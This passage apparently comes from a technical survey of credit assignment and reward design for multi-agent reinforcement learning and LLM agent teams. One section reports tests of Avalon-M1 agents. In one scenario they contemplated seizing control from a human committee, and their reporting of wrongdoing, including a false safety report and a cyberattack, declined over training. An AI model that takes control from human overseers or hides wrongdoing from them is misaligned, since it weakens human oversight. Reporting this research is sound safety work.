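Suppose two models have two turns and γ = 1. If one opens with a rough but useful idea that scores 0.4, and the final answers score 0.9 and 0.8, its reward for the opening is (0.4 + 0.85)/2 = 0.625. If it opens with a safer idea that scores 0.5 but leads to final answers of 0.6 and 0.5, it gets a reward of 0.525. This is a compromise between individual and team rewards, because each model's reward combines the score for its current answer with both models' later scores. In the last turn, each model's reward is only its own score.

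Park and colleagues use a simplified game to explain why training one model alone is not enough. Working independently pays 0.5 now, say, and collaborating pays 0.3 but may lead to a solution worth 1. In the simplest version with two turns, an agent whose partner collaborates with probability p should do the same only if

p × (1 − 0.5) ≥ 0.5 − 0.3

or p ≥ 0.4. In longer simulated games with other payoffs, an agent tended to avoid collaboration even when its fixed partner collaborated 50% to 70% of the time, while two agents that adapted to each other collaborated much more. In experiments with real language models on mathematics and language inference, training together improved joint performance, including on kinds of task that were not in the training data, while training models individually did not produce effective collaboration.

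In Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, an orchestrator splits a task into parts and creates sub-agents to carry them out. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and kept the sub-agents' weights frozen. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains that training them too would make it unclear which agent deserved credit and would make training unstable. For the orchestrator, frozen sub-agents are part of the environment, so this is again a problem with one learner. Kimi's announcement describes swarms of up to 100 sub-agents that take up to 1,500 steps in total.

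Moonshot encouraged parallel work with training tasks that were hard to finish one step at a time. It measured progress in critical steps, which count only the longest branch when several run at once. Three sub-agents that take 10, 12 and 20 steps side by side use 20 critical steps, not 42. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), this penalises an orchestrator that creates sub-agents without making real progress in parallel. Because the sub-agents are frozen, they never learn from the team's results.

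### Avalon-M1: the same credit for every token

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained every agent on one team reward, an option Moonshot had avoided, and did not estimate individual contributions. A "CEO" agent can hire up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. All the agents use one 120-billion-parameter language model with the same weights, and differ only in their instructions and what they have seen so far.

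The team's return adds up the rewards of every agent k at every token t, without discounting:

R = Σₖ Σₜ r(k, t)

The system attempts each task 16 times and compares R across the attempts. Each attempt gets a single number, the advantage, which training applies to every token the team's agents wrote. Suppose the task is to rebuild a program, and one team passes 70% of the tests when the average is 60%. Training then makes everything that team wrote more likely, even the work of a specialist who spent an hour on a useless file. This can still work over many attempts if useless work is more common in the teams that do badly, but the signal is very noisy. Zarov and colleagues needed large batches, which grew from 200 groups of attempts to as many as 900.

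A team reward by itself gives agents no reason to work in parallel, because one agent and nine agents that eventually pass the same tests earn the same R. Zarov and colleagues therefore stopped each attempt at a deadline, which rose from two hours to just over five during training, and counted only the reward earned by then. If one agent passes 10 tests an hour, it passes 20 by a two-hour deadline. Three specialists working at the same rate pass 45, even if they spend the first half hour planning. But if the program has only 20 tests, both approaches earn the same, because finishing early brings no bonus. The method also needs tasks where unfinished work has a measurable value, such as the share of tests passed or the current value of a portfolio.

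Zarov and colleagues added to the deadline's pressure to form teams by penalising teams that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed. They also subtracted small amounts for faulty use of tools.

After 200 training steps across 147 environments, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. This average covers four settings, from a single agent to a team with eight hires, so it includes improvement in solo work. With the trained model, teams with eight hires beat a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and by an average of 3.6 percentage points over all 16. On IMO-ProofBench-Advanced, a set of difficult mathematical proofs, a single agent scored 23.8%, a team with eight hires scored 39.0%, and a team with four hires scored 45.2%.

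A team of eight agents also uses far more computation than one agent. To control for this, Zarov and colleagues made a single agent keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team. They also ran eight agents that never communicated and had the same model select one of their answers. The table shows five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | One agent | Eight hires | One agent, as many tokens | Eight separate agents |
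|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (proofs) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| DRACO-Internal (research) | 50.5% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| BrowseComp-Internal (search) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (software) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

On the benchmarks where the team beat a single agent, letting one agent think longer recovered about four fifths of the pooled gain, so most of the improvement in scores comes from extra computation rather than teamwork. The team's clearer benefit is speed. It reached similar average scores in about a third of the time taken by the single agent that wrote as many tokens, and in just over half the time taken by the eight separate agents, according to an estimate that excludes delays from busy servers.

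Sunehag and colleagues had suggested sharing weights to avoid lazy agents under a shared reward, since one agent can't fall behind the others in skill if all use the same network. An agent can still do little in a particular role, though. In Avalon-M1, the amount of code grew roughly as the number of specialists to the power of 0.41, so eight specialists wrote only about 2.3 times as much as one. This is weak evidence of idleness, because many tasks required a program of fixed size and some specialists tested or reviewed code. Other measures suggest more teamwork. The share of teams in which someone reviewed a colleague's work rose from 40% to 67%, and the share in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to almost 60%.

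The results show that a team of nine can learn from a flat team reward, which Moonshot's choice had left in doubt, but not that this reward is better than the alternatives. Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparison team with individual credit, and they lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same environments with the same amount of computation. One comparison suggests that training matters. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA built from the same base model, scored lower as a team than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. But it had not practised with these tools, so its lower team scores may reflect unfamiliarity with them rather than weaker coordination. Zarov and colleagues are unsure whether the method would work for hundreds of agents, since longer tasks, larger teams and more varied environments all make the reward signal noisier.

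### Refusing to do harm, but reporting it less

A shared reward stops agents from gaining at the expense of the team, but it gives them no reason to consider anyone outside the team unless the reward includes that person's interests. Zarov and colleagues tested how the model behaved towards outsiders in scenarios that were not part of its training. They ran each scenario 30 times at each of ten points in training.

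| Scenario | Harmful act | Reports to people outside the team |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could take control from a human committee | No agent did so in 300 runs | Every run at step 50, at most 7% of runs from step 100 |
| A company wants engineers to sign a false safety report | At least 99% refused at every point | 68% of engineers at step 50, 36–38% at steps 165–170, 53% at step 200 |
| Other agents urge a cyberattack to pass an evaluation | No agent joined the attack | 77% of runs at step 50, at most 3% from step 150 |

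In the false-report scenario, reporting recovered to 68% at step 190 before falling again, and the change from step 50 to step 200 was not statistically significant. In the other two scenarios, the decline lasted. The agents mostly still recognised the problem. At every point in the takeover scenario, 88% to 98% of them considered taking control, but none did. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent thought about alerting the evaluation team in at least 90% of runs until step 190, and in 70% at step 200.

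Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it, but their experiments do not isolate the cause. They did not train a model alone on the same tasks, so they cannot tell whether the shared reward contributed or whether any long reinforcement learning run would have had the same effect. They cite a 2025 study in which single agents also reported wrongdoing less often when their tasks were more complex or they had other options. The agents that urged the cyberattack also ran on a different version of the model at the last three points, although reporting had almost stopped by then.

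The habit of helping teammates did not carry over reliably to games in which each agent had its own payoff. In one, eight agents each chose between a safe reward and a larger one that required at least six of them to cooperate. The share that chose to cooperate fell from 98% to 56% over training. The agents expressed more worry that the others would not cooperate, but did not talk more about their own interests. In another game, agents could contribute money to a common fund. When they could punish those who gave too little, they contributed 94% to 97% of their money throughout training. Without punishment, contributions peaked at 81%, dropped to 31% and ended at around 50%.

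## Rewarding each agent for its own contribution

The fifty cleaning robots with a shared reward each needed 1,600 trials instead of 32 because their teammates' results varied by chance. *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell and Ng, 2005) proved that a large team can need a similar increase in trials even when the rewards contain no randomness, because one number per trial carries so little information.

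### How much information a group reward carries

In the construction, each of n agents chooses once between two actions. For each agent, a coin toss decides in advance which action is right. The right action earns a local reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0, and the group reward is the average of the local rewards. The learner can try one joint action per trial and sees only the group reward. It must find a joint action whose group reward is within ε of the maximum, where ε is below 0.05.

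The proof counts the answers the learner could give:

1. The average of n zeros and ones has only n + 1 possible values. After m trials, the learner has seen one of at most (n + 1)^m sequences of rewards, so it can end up with at most (n + 1)^m different joint actions.
2. A joint action picked without any information is right for about half of the agents. The probability that it is right for at least 90% of them is no more than exp(−0.32n).
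3. The probability that any of the learner's possible answers is that good is therefore at most (n + 1)^m × exp(−0.32n). If this is below 1/4, the learner falls short on at least one set of coin tosses.

Solving for m gives the number of trials the learner needs:

m ≥ (0.32n + log(1/4)) / log(n + 1)

This grows almost in proportion to n. In Bagnell and Ng's example of 100,000 traffic lights that get one trial a day, the formula gives about 2,800 days, or more than seven years. They put the figure on the order of 100,000 days, but the proof guarantees only the smaller number. For fifty agents the formula gives four trials, so the theorem gives no reason to avoid a shared reward for a small team.

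If each agent sees its own local reward, one trial is enough to find the right action. An agent that receives 1 keeps its action, and an agent that receives 0 switches. Noise makes this slower, but not by much. Suppose the right action earns 1 with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. Each trial then points to the right action 80% of the time, and an agent that follows the majority of its trials errs with probability at most exp(−0.18m) after m trials. Fifty trials are enough for all agents in a team of 400 to be right with 95% probability, and 81 are enough for a team of 100,000.

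Bagnell and Ng prove that this logarithmic growth, O(log n), also holds for tasks with many steps if several conditions are met. The group reward must be an average of local rewards, each of which depends only on one agent's own state and action. Only a limited number of neighbours may influence an agent's next state, and the learner must know which agents these are. The learner also needs an exploration policy that tries every combination of neighbouring states and actions often enough. Bagnell and Ng call this a fairly strong assumption, but add that random actions can suffice if the learner has more data.

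In this theorem, the learner collects every agent's local rewards and uses them only as data to estimate a model of the whole system. It then searches for the policy with the highest group return, which can still take a lot of computation. Because the agents do not pursue their own local rewards, they have no incentive to act against the group.

Their experiments include both uses of local rewards. In the first, hundreds of agents faced the noisy choice described above. A learner that had to work out the local rewards from the group average needed more trials than one that observed them. In the second, each agent looked after one computer in a ring, where a computer was more likely to fail if its neighbour had failed. The agents learned with REINFORCE, a simple method that makes an action more likely when a high return follows it. With the group reward, the number of trials they needed grew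 roughly in proportion to the number of computers, but with rewards from each agent's neighbourhood it stayed about the same, even in networks of more than 100 computers.

In the second experiment each agent did maximise its local reward, and Bagnell and Ng warn that such learners may miss the group's optimum. The two robots in the flat missed it when each received a reward for its own dirt and both went to room A.

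The lower bound also depends on each agent having a separate fact to learn. If the same behaviour is right for many agents and they share one neural network, as in Avalon-M1, there is much less to learn than one fact per agent.

### Factored and learnable rewards

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) sets two requirements for a reward that is as informative as a local one but doesn't set the agents against the group. The reward should be factored, meaning that when one agent changes its action and the others keep theirs, its reward rises if and only if the group's result rises. It should also be learnable, meaning that it depends strongly on the agent's own action and weakly on everyone else's.

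A shared reward is always factored, but it is hard to learn from in a large team. Rewarding each robot for the dirt it collects makes learning easy, but that reward is not factored, even though the robots' rewards add up to the group's result. Individual rewards that add up to the group's result are therefore not necessarily factored.

To get a factored reward, we can start from the group's result G and subtract a term D that the agent has no influence over:

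reward for agent i = G(all actions) − D(the other agents' actions)

When agent i changes its action, D stays the same, so the agent's reward changes by exactly as much as G. This is true for any D, which leaves the designer free to choose the D that cancels most of the other agents' influence. An obvious choice is the result the group would have had without agent i. This gives the difference reward:

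G(everyone) − G(everyone except agent i)

Subtracting what the other forty-nine robots removed from the total for all fifty leaves the dirt that one robot removed. This eliminates the noise from its teammates, so the robot needs 32 trials again.

In that case the difference reward equals the local reward, but the two differ when agents interfere with each other. Suppose x agents attend a bar and share a total value of x(10 − x) equally, while those who stay home get 0. If seven attend, each gets 3, so a selfish agent among them prefers attending to staying home. A selfish agent will attend whenever fewer than nine others do, so attendance rises to at least 9, where the group's value is at most 9.

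The difference reward for one of the seven attenders is 7 × 3 − 6 × 4 = −3. Staying at home still gives 0, so the agent stops attending. At x = 6 the difference reward is −1, so another agent stops. At x = 5 it is +1, so the five attenders keep attending, and a sixth would get −1. Attendance settles at 5, where the group's value is at its maximum of 25.

| Other agents at the bar | Group value if the agent stays home | Group value if it attends | Equal share if it attends | Difference reward if it attends |
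|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 25 | 24 | 4 | −1 |
| 6 | 24 | 21 | 3 | −3 |
| 7 | 21 | 16 | 2 | −5 |
| 8 | 16 | 9 | 1 | −7 |

A shared reward has the same optimum but is harder to learn from. Suppose an agent stays home one night when eight others attend, then attends the next night with five others. The shared reward rises from 16 to 24 because fewer others came, so the agent could wrongly learn that attending helped. Its difference reward falls from 0 to −1 because its attendance lowered the shared reward by 1.

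Wolpert and colleagues tested all three rewards on a larger version. Each week, 168 agents picked one of seven nights, and a night was most valuable when six agents chose it. When only one night counted, agents with the shared reward took 1,250 weeks to reach the optimum, about five times as long as agents with the difference reward. When all seven nights counted equally, agents with the shared reward took 6,500 weeks, more than thirty times as long. Equal shares led to poor results that got worse over time.

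In a typical week of the seven-night version, the agents with the difference reward sent six people to each of six nights and the other 132 to the seventh. This split gives the highest total reward, but the 132 people on the crowded night have a bad evening. That doesn't matter if the agents are parts of one machine, but it would if each acted for a different person.

The choice of D can matter a great deal. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert compared the difference reward with a version they call the aristocrat utility, which subtracts the average result over the agent's possible actions. Under mild approximations, the aristocrat utility is the most learnable reward of the form G − D.

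In their test, each agent controlled one faulty measuring device and decided whether to include its reading. The group's goal was to bring the average error of the included devices as close to zero as possible. With 100 devices and 200 steps, agents with the shared reward struggled to learn, while those with the aristocrat utility did best and beat a simple search. With 1,000 devices, their lead over the search grew to a factor of twenty. Only the aristocrat utility made good use of the extra devices; results with every other method, including the ordinary difference reward, improved at about the same rate as with random selection. Tumer and Wolpert note that no reward can in general be both factored and completely free of the other agents' influence.

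### Counterfactuals inside the learner

Computing the difference reward requires knowing what the group would have achieved without the agent. In the bar problem this is easy, because the agent only has to know how many others came on its night. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* even lists the shared reward's need for centralised communication as a drawback. In most tasks, though, the designer has to either know the reward function or rerun a simulator for each agent, which means fifty extra simulations for a team of fifty. The designer also has to decide what to substitute for the missing agent's action. Any fixed choice gives a factored reward, but some choices leave more noise in it than others.

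Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, moved the subtraction from the reward into the learning algorithm. Their method, COMA, trains a critic, a neural network that estimates the team's return Q(s, a) from the full state s and the joint action a. Each agent i then learns from

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by a′)

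The sum is over agent i's possible actions a′, and πᵢ(a′) is the probability that the agent takes action a′. The formula has the same form as the aristocrat utility, but uses the critic's estimate instead of the reward.

Suppose six others are at the bar and an agent attends half the time. The critic estimates a value of 21 if the agent attends and 24 if it stays home, so the baseline is 22.5. Subtracting the baseline gives −1.5 for attending and +1.5 for staying home. These average to zero, so the subtraction removes noise without changing the average direction of learning. The agents still share one reward, and they need the critic only during training.

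In COMA, Foerster and colleagues feed the other agents' actions into the critic, which outputs one value for each action the remaining agent could take. A critic with a separate output for every joint action would be far too large. In StarCraft battles where each unit could see only a small area, COMA significantly improved average performance over other multi-agent methods that use critics. Its best agents were competitive with central controllers that had access to the full state.

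COMA needs no simulator or neutral action, but it needs an accurate critic. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) argue that such a critic is hard to train because it learns partly from its own changing estimates and its task becomes harder with each additional agent. They return to subtracting from the reward itself. If the reward function is unknown, they train a network to learn it from observed rewards, which is easier because those rewards don't change as the network learns. They report that this significantly outperforms other methods of this type, particularly with more agents.

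Castellini and colleagues' proof that their subtraction leaves the average direction of learning unchanged has a gap. They treat the subtracted term as independent of the agent's current action, but the term includes rewards in later states, which that action may affect. Suppose a robot opens a door, and at the next step the team earns 10 whatever anyone does then. The difference reward at that step is 10 − 10 = 0, so the robot gets no credit for opening the door. COMA doesn't have this problem, because an accurate critic includes the later 10 in the value of opening the door. Wolpert and colleagues avoid it too, because their definition removes an agent's later effects along with its action.

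### Shapley values

Difference rewards can also give no credit to agents that can replace one another, even when the team needs at least one of them. Suppose agent A finds a document, and either B or C can analyse it. The team earns 1 if A and at least one of the others do their part, and 0 otherwise. When all three do their part, A's difference reward is 1 because the team would earn 0 without A. B and C each get 0 because the team would still earn 1 if only one of them were removed, although it would fail if both were.

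The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, credits each agent with the amount by which the team's result rises when that agent joins, averaged over every order in which the agents could have joined.

| Order of joining | Agent whose arrival raises the result from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

Averaging over the six orders gives A a value of 2/3 and B and C 1/6 each. Shapley values always add up to the group's result, but calculating them exactly requires the result of every subset of agents, which means 8 subsets for three agents and over a million for twenty.

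Shapley values are not factored in general, either. All the attenders in the bar problem contribute in the same way, so each one's Shapley value is an equal share of the total. With seven attenders that is 3, and agents that maximised it would overcrowd the bar just as selfish ones do. The Shapley value divides a result fairly, but a fair share of a bad result can still be worth more to an agent than staying away.

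### Credit for language models that use tools

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, a method that assigns individual credit in teams of language models. A planner divides a question into subtasks, and workers search the web or run code to complete them. All of them use the same 8-billion-parameter model with different instructions. In the experiments, each agent's reward was

0.9 × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.9 × own credit + 0.1 × quality of its tool calls

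To calculate a worker's credit, the system hides that worker's output and checks whether the final answer is correct without it. The credit is 1 if hiding the output turns a correct answer into a wrong one, −1 if it turns a wrong answer into a correct one, and 0 if nothing changes. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. Removing one agent at a time gives a difference reward, although *Who Deserves the Reward?* presents it as an approximation of the Shapley value. In the example with the document, B and C would both get a credit of 0, not 1/6.

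The table compares SHARP with MATPO, a similar system of planner and workers in which all agents receive the same reward.

| Benchmark | MATPO | SHARP |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (questions that need several facts) | 47.00 | 50.76 |
| GAIA-text (tasks for a general assistant) | 31.65 | 33.70 |
| WebWalkerQA (finding facts across web pages) | 7.47 | 8.50 |
| FRAMES (retrieval and reasoning) | 37.10 | 37.29 |
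| Average | 30.81 | 32.56 |

SHARP did better on all four, but the gains are modest. The MuSiQue test has only 200 questions, so its gain of 3.76 points is about seven or eight questions. Giving individual credit only to the planner raised the score to 47.60, and giving it only to the workers raised it to 48.00. These gains amount to one or two questions, too few to show whose credit matters more.

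The extra calculations nearly doubled the time for each training batch, from about 684 to 1,345 seconds. *Who Deserves the Reward?* argues that the system can calculate the credits in parallel, and that the calculations add time only during training. The trained system also used fewer tokens to answer a question, about 8,300 compared with 9,100.

Noise is a harder problem. In one example, a worker found that a percentage was 92, and when the system hid this, the planner guessed 85, but it might have guessed differently on another attempt. Suppose the planner is right 80% of the time with a worker's help and 50% without it. The worker's true contribution is then 0.3. But if the two answers are independent, the credit from a single comparison has a standard deviation of 0.64, compared with 0.40 for the shared result alone. Subtraction adds noise here, whereas it removed noise in the fifty-robot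 example because the teammates' results were the same in both terms. Averaging over more attempts would reduce the noise but take more computation.

Most credits were also zero. After training with SHARP, about 13% of the calls to workers helped and 4% did harm. The remaining 83% changed nothing, either because the worker's output was useless or because the planner could manage without it. The credit doesn't distinguish between these cases.

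Individual credit also inherits any mistake in the group reward. One question asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker reported, correctly, that formal parties did not yet exist. Without that report, the planner leaned towards the Democratic-Republicans, a party founded later. The system classed the worker as harmful, so the benchmark presumably expected the name of a party. (A later section covers a test of counterfactual rewards in radiology.)

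### Combining local rewards

Where local rewards already exist, adding them up and then trying to recover each agent's part wastes information. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, keep the local rewards separate and give each agent only those its action could have affected. Their dependence graph records which agents can influence one another's next state. If Tⱼᵢ is the number of steps before agent j's action can first reach agent i, then agent j learns from

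Σᵢ Σ γᵏ rᵢ(k), where k starts at Tⱼᵢ

Here rᵢ(k) is agent i's local reward k steps after the action.

Suppose robots stand in a row, and each can affect only its immediate neighbours at each step. A robot's action can affect its own reward at once, its neighbours' rewards after one step, and the reward of a robot five places away only after five steps. The distant robot's earlier rewards add only noise to the estimate of that action's effect, so leaving them out doesn't change the average learning update.

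This method is equivalent to learning from local rewards if no agent affects another, and to the usual method of crediting each agent with the group's total reward if every agent immediately affects all the others. Le and Ta prove a bound on the number of samples needed, which falls as the connections between agents become sparser. For N agents that never interact, the bound is smaller than the usual method's by a factor of about N.

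The true graph is usually unknown, so they also learn an approximation. A network predicts agent j's action from the states of agents i and j and agent i's next state. If its predictions are clearly better than those made from agent j's state alone, agent j's action must have affected agent i, and the graph gets a connection from j to i.

On six foraging tasks, independent PPO learners scored 0.89 with the learned graph, 0.66 with local rewards and 0.68 with the global reward. With a critic that uses information from the whole team, the scores were 0.85, 0.58 and 0.77. The learned graph did not improve scores on SMAClite, a set of combat tasks. Le and Ta acknowledge that their method assumes agents can tell from their local state who may influence them, which is often untrue. The learned graph may also miss influence that comes from an agent's state rather than its action.

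If only a group reward is available, the learner can try to split it. Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Locality Matters*, train one network per agent to output a local reward rᵢ from that agent's state and action, and adjust the networks to minimise

(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ − group reward)²

The LOMAQ algorithm uses these local rewards to learn separate values for parts of the team. Like QMIX, it restricts how those values combine, so that the team still maximises the total value when each agent chooses its own action.

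They tested LOMAQ with 15 agents on two tasks. In one, each agent balanced a pole on a cart, and springs connected neighbouring carts. In the other, the agents had to cover as many landmarks as possible. LOMAQ learned faster and performed better than all the methods they compared it with, and it was only slightly slower when it had to learn how to split the reward. Independent learners with local rewards also learned quickly but settled on a worse solution, as Bagnell and Ng had warned. An agent rewarded only for keeping its own pole upright is not penalised for jolting its neighbour through the spring.

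A learned split still gets all its information about rewards from the group's total, so Bagnell and Ng's lower bound applies to it. Their slower learner similarly estimated local rewards from the group average. With 15 agents the bound is only about one trial, so Zohar and colleagues' experiments don't show how well the split would work with thousands of agents.

Summing individual rewards also fails when agents' contributions overlap. Zohar and colleagues placed two agents near one landmark, which was worth 1 whether one or both of them covered it. The learned individual rewards added up to 2 when both were there. Adding a term for the pair corrected the total, but without further constraints that term accounted for the whole reward and the individual rewards fell to zero, so the agents were back to a shared reward. A small penalty on the pair term restored the individual rewards and kept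 the correction for overlap. The number of possible terms grows exponentially with the number of neighbours, so in larger groups they focus on terms that involve only a few agents.

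## Searching for rewards that make limited agents perform well

Under difference rewards, each agent learns from something other than the group's result, although the designer still judges the team by that result. A single agent can also benefit from learning or planning with one reward, the guidance reward, while the designer judges the outcome by another, the evaluation reward. Most designers use the same function for both. But if an agent has little time to learn or can't plan far ahead, a different guidance reward may help it earn more evaluation reward.

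### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the choice of a guidance reward as a search problem. Given an agent, a set of candidate rewards and a distribution of environments, the optimal reward is

R* = argmax over R of E[F(h)]

Here h is the whole history that the agent produces while learning from R, and F(h) is the evaluation score of that history. Singh and colleagues call F fitness because they wanted to explain how evolution might have shaped animals' rewards. The agent is part of the definition, so two agents with the same task can have different optimal rewards.

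In the first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each meal added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The agent used Q-learning, which would eventually find the best policy if only meals were rewarded, but 75,000 steps were too few for that.

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards based on hunger and thirst. Many led to more meals than any reward based on meals alone, and all of these better rewards penalised thirst. The best gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. This difference of 0.04 was close to ideal. Agents with much larger penalties for thirst stayed hydrated but ate too rarely.

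In a second experiment, food appeared inside boxes, but only in the second half of each agent's life. The best of 54,000 rewards made opening a box slightly rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward practised opening the boxes while they were empty and could get the food as soon as it appeared.

### A planner that sees two steps ahead

Limited foresight has a similar effect. Suppose a cleaning robot works in a corridor of 11 cells, numbered 0 to 10. It starts in cell 0, and there is dirt in cell 10. The evaluation reward is 1 each time the robot reaches the dirt, and new dirt then appears at the other end. The robot knows the corridor but considers only its next two moves.

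Until the robot reaches cell 8, every plan it can consider earns 0, so it moves left or right at random. It needs 64 moves on average to get to cell 8 and two more to reach the dirt. With a small bonus for entering cells it has not visited recently, the robot walks straight down the corridor and reaches the dirt in 10 moves. A robot that could plan ten moves ahead would do this without the bonus.

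The theorem on potential shaping doesn't rule out such a gain. For a planner that stops after d steps, the shaping rewards add up to γᵈΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀), and the first term depends on where the plan ends. A potential that rises towards the dirt would therefore also help the robot, but the designer would have to know where the dirt is, which the bonus for unvisited cells doesn't require.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested a bonus of this kind on a grid with three dead-end corridors, where an agent looked for worms. They searched for the best weights at each planning depth. An agent with depth 0 acted at random under any reward, and an agent with depth 8 or more could always see the worm and gained nothing from the bonus. The bonus helped greatly at depths in between, where some agents did at least as well with it as agents that planned two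 steps further using the evaluation reward.

They also tested an agent with unlimited planning depth that could see a worm only when standing on it:

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Acts at random | 6.0 |
| Plans with the evaluation reward | 0.009 |
| Plans with the best guidance reward found | 74.5 |
| Also remembers where it has already looked | 115.3 |

Planning with the evaluation reward was far worse than acting at random, probably because the agent kept returning to where it last ate, while the next worm always appeared somewhere else. The best guidance reward had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on actions the agent had not taken recently. This reward is suited to the agent's particular weakness, and an agent with better sight and memory might use it to pursue novelty and neglect the worms. A designer who improves the agent therefore has to repeat the search.

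### Improving the reward during one lifetime

Testing thousands of rewards requires thousands of simulated lifetimes. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead adjust the guidance reward while the agent acts. The reward is a weighted sum of features φ with weights θ. At each step the agent plans d steps ahead and picks an action with the Boltzmann formula. Changing θ changes the plans, which changes the behaviour and so the evaluation return. The gradient therefore has two factors:

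∂(evaluation return)/∂θ = ∂(evaluation return)/∂(policy) × ∂(policy)/∂θ

Ordinary policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE already estimate the first factor from experience. The second requires the effect of θ on the planned action values:

∂Q_d(s, a)/∂θ = φ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) ∂Q_{d−1}(s′, a*)/∂θ

where a* is the best action in s′ according to the rest of the plan. This is the discounted total of each feature along the best plan that starts with a, so the agent can compute it as it plans.

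Suppose the robot in the corridor is equally likely to go on or turn back. The best plan after going on collects 1.8 units of the feature for unvisited cells, and the best plan after turning back collects 0.5, for an average of 1.15. If the robot goes on and then earns evaluation reward, the weight on that feature rises in proportion to 1.8 − 1.15 = 0.65, whereas turning back and earning the same reward lowers the weight by the same amount. The algorithm keeps a decaying average of these differences, so earlier actions also affect how a reward changes the weight.

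Sorg and colleagues prove that the weights converge, typically to a local optimum, if the agent's model of the environment stays fixed and some technical conditions hold. In a version of the worm task where the food was never more than six steps away, agents that planned fewer than six steps ahead did significantly better when they adjusted their rewards. With a few features based on recent visits, agents that planned three to five steps ahead learned to behave optimally, but those that planned fewer steps ahead did not.

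When each combination of observation and action had its own adjustable reward, planners of every depth reached the optimum. They did so even when the agent's model left out the walls, although learning then took more than ten times as long. But a table of separate rewards can reproduce any policy, so it loses the simplicity that makes a reward worth having. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards For Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) later extended the framework from planners to agents that learn a policy directly.

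### Separate rewards for a team with one goal

In a team, each agent has a further limitation, because it doesn't know what the others will do. Liu, Singh and colleagues, in *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, keep one evaluation reward for the team but allow each agent its own guidance reward. They define the optimal rewards jointly:

(R₁*, …, Rₙ*) = argmax over R₁, …, Rₙ of E[average team reward per step]

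The search must cover all the agents' rewards jointly because the best reward for one agent depends on how the others behave. Unlike difference rewards, these rewards need not be factored, so an agent may receive a bonus for exploring even when that step does nothing for the team.

If the candidates include the team reward, the best combination can't be worse than giving everyone the team reward. But the search uses computing time that the agents could spend on planning, so Liu and colleagues compared the results of three systems at equal computing time per decision. In the first, both agents planned with the team reward. In the second, they learned one guidance reward that both used. In the third, each learned its own. Every learned reward was the team reward plus an adjustable weight on visiting places the agent had not been to recently. The agents had a perfect model of the environment,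 predicted each other's actions from past frequencies, and couldn't communicate.

In the Food-Shelter task, two agents share a 7 × 5 grid. The team earns 1 for gathering food, which then reappears at the end of another corridor. The shelter breaks with probability 0.3 at each step, and the team loses 1 for every step it stays broken. The chance that it remains intact for ten steps is less than 3%, so one agent should stay to repair it while the other forages. In Pursuit, two agents on a 5 × 5 grid earn 1 each time they trap a fleeing prey in a corner, and neither agent needs a special role.

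| Guidance reward | Food-Shelter | Pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward for both | Far behind | Well behind |
| One learned reward for both | Slightly behind the best | Best |
| A separate learned reward for each | Best | Second |

In both tasks, learning a reward worked better than using the team reward at every amount of computing time tested. In Pursuit, learning separate rewards scored lower than learning one shared reward. The learning process must be the cause, because the agents could have learned identical rewards. The system with one learned reward averaged the two agents' gradients, which probably made its updates less noisy when both agents needed the same reward.

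Liu and colleagues measured the division of roles in Food-Shelter by calculating the share of each agent's useful work that was gathering food, then taking the difference between the two shares. If one agent gathers food 90 times and makes 10 repairs, and the other gathers 20 times and makes 80 repairs, the difference is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Over 100 runs of 5,000 steps, this measure approached 1 much more often with separate learned rewards than with the team reward. One agent usually learned a small positive weight on exploring, while the other's weight stayed near zero, which kept it at the shelter. Agents earned less in runs where their weights did not separate this way.

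When the agents could plan far enough ahead, those with the team reward divided the work as well as those with separate rewards, or better. So a shared reward doesn't prevent specialisation, but limited agents may need separate rewards to specialise. The experiments cover only two agents, each with one adjustable number.

### What potential shaping preserves in a game

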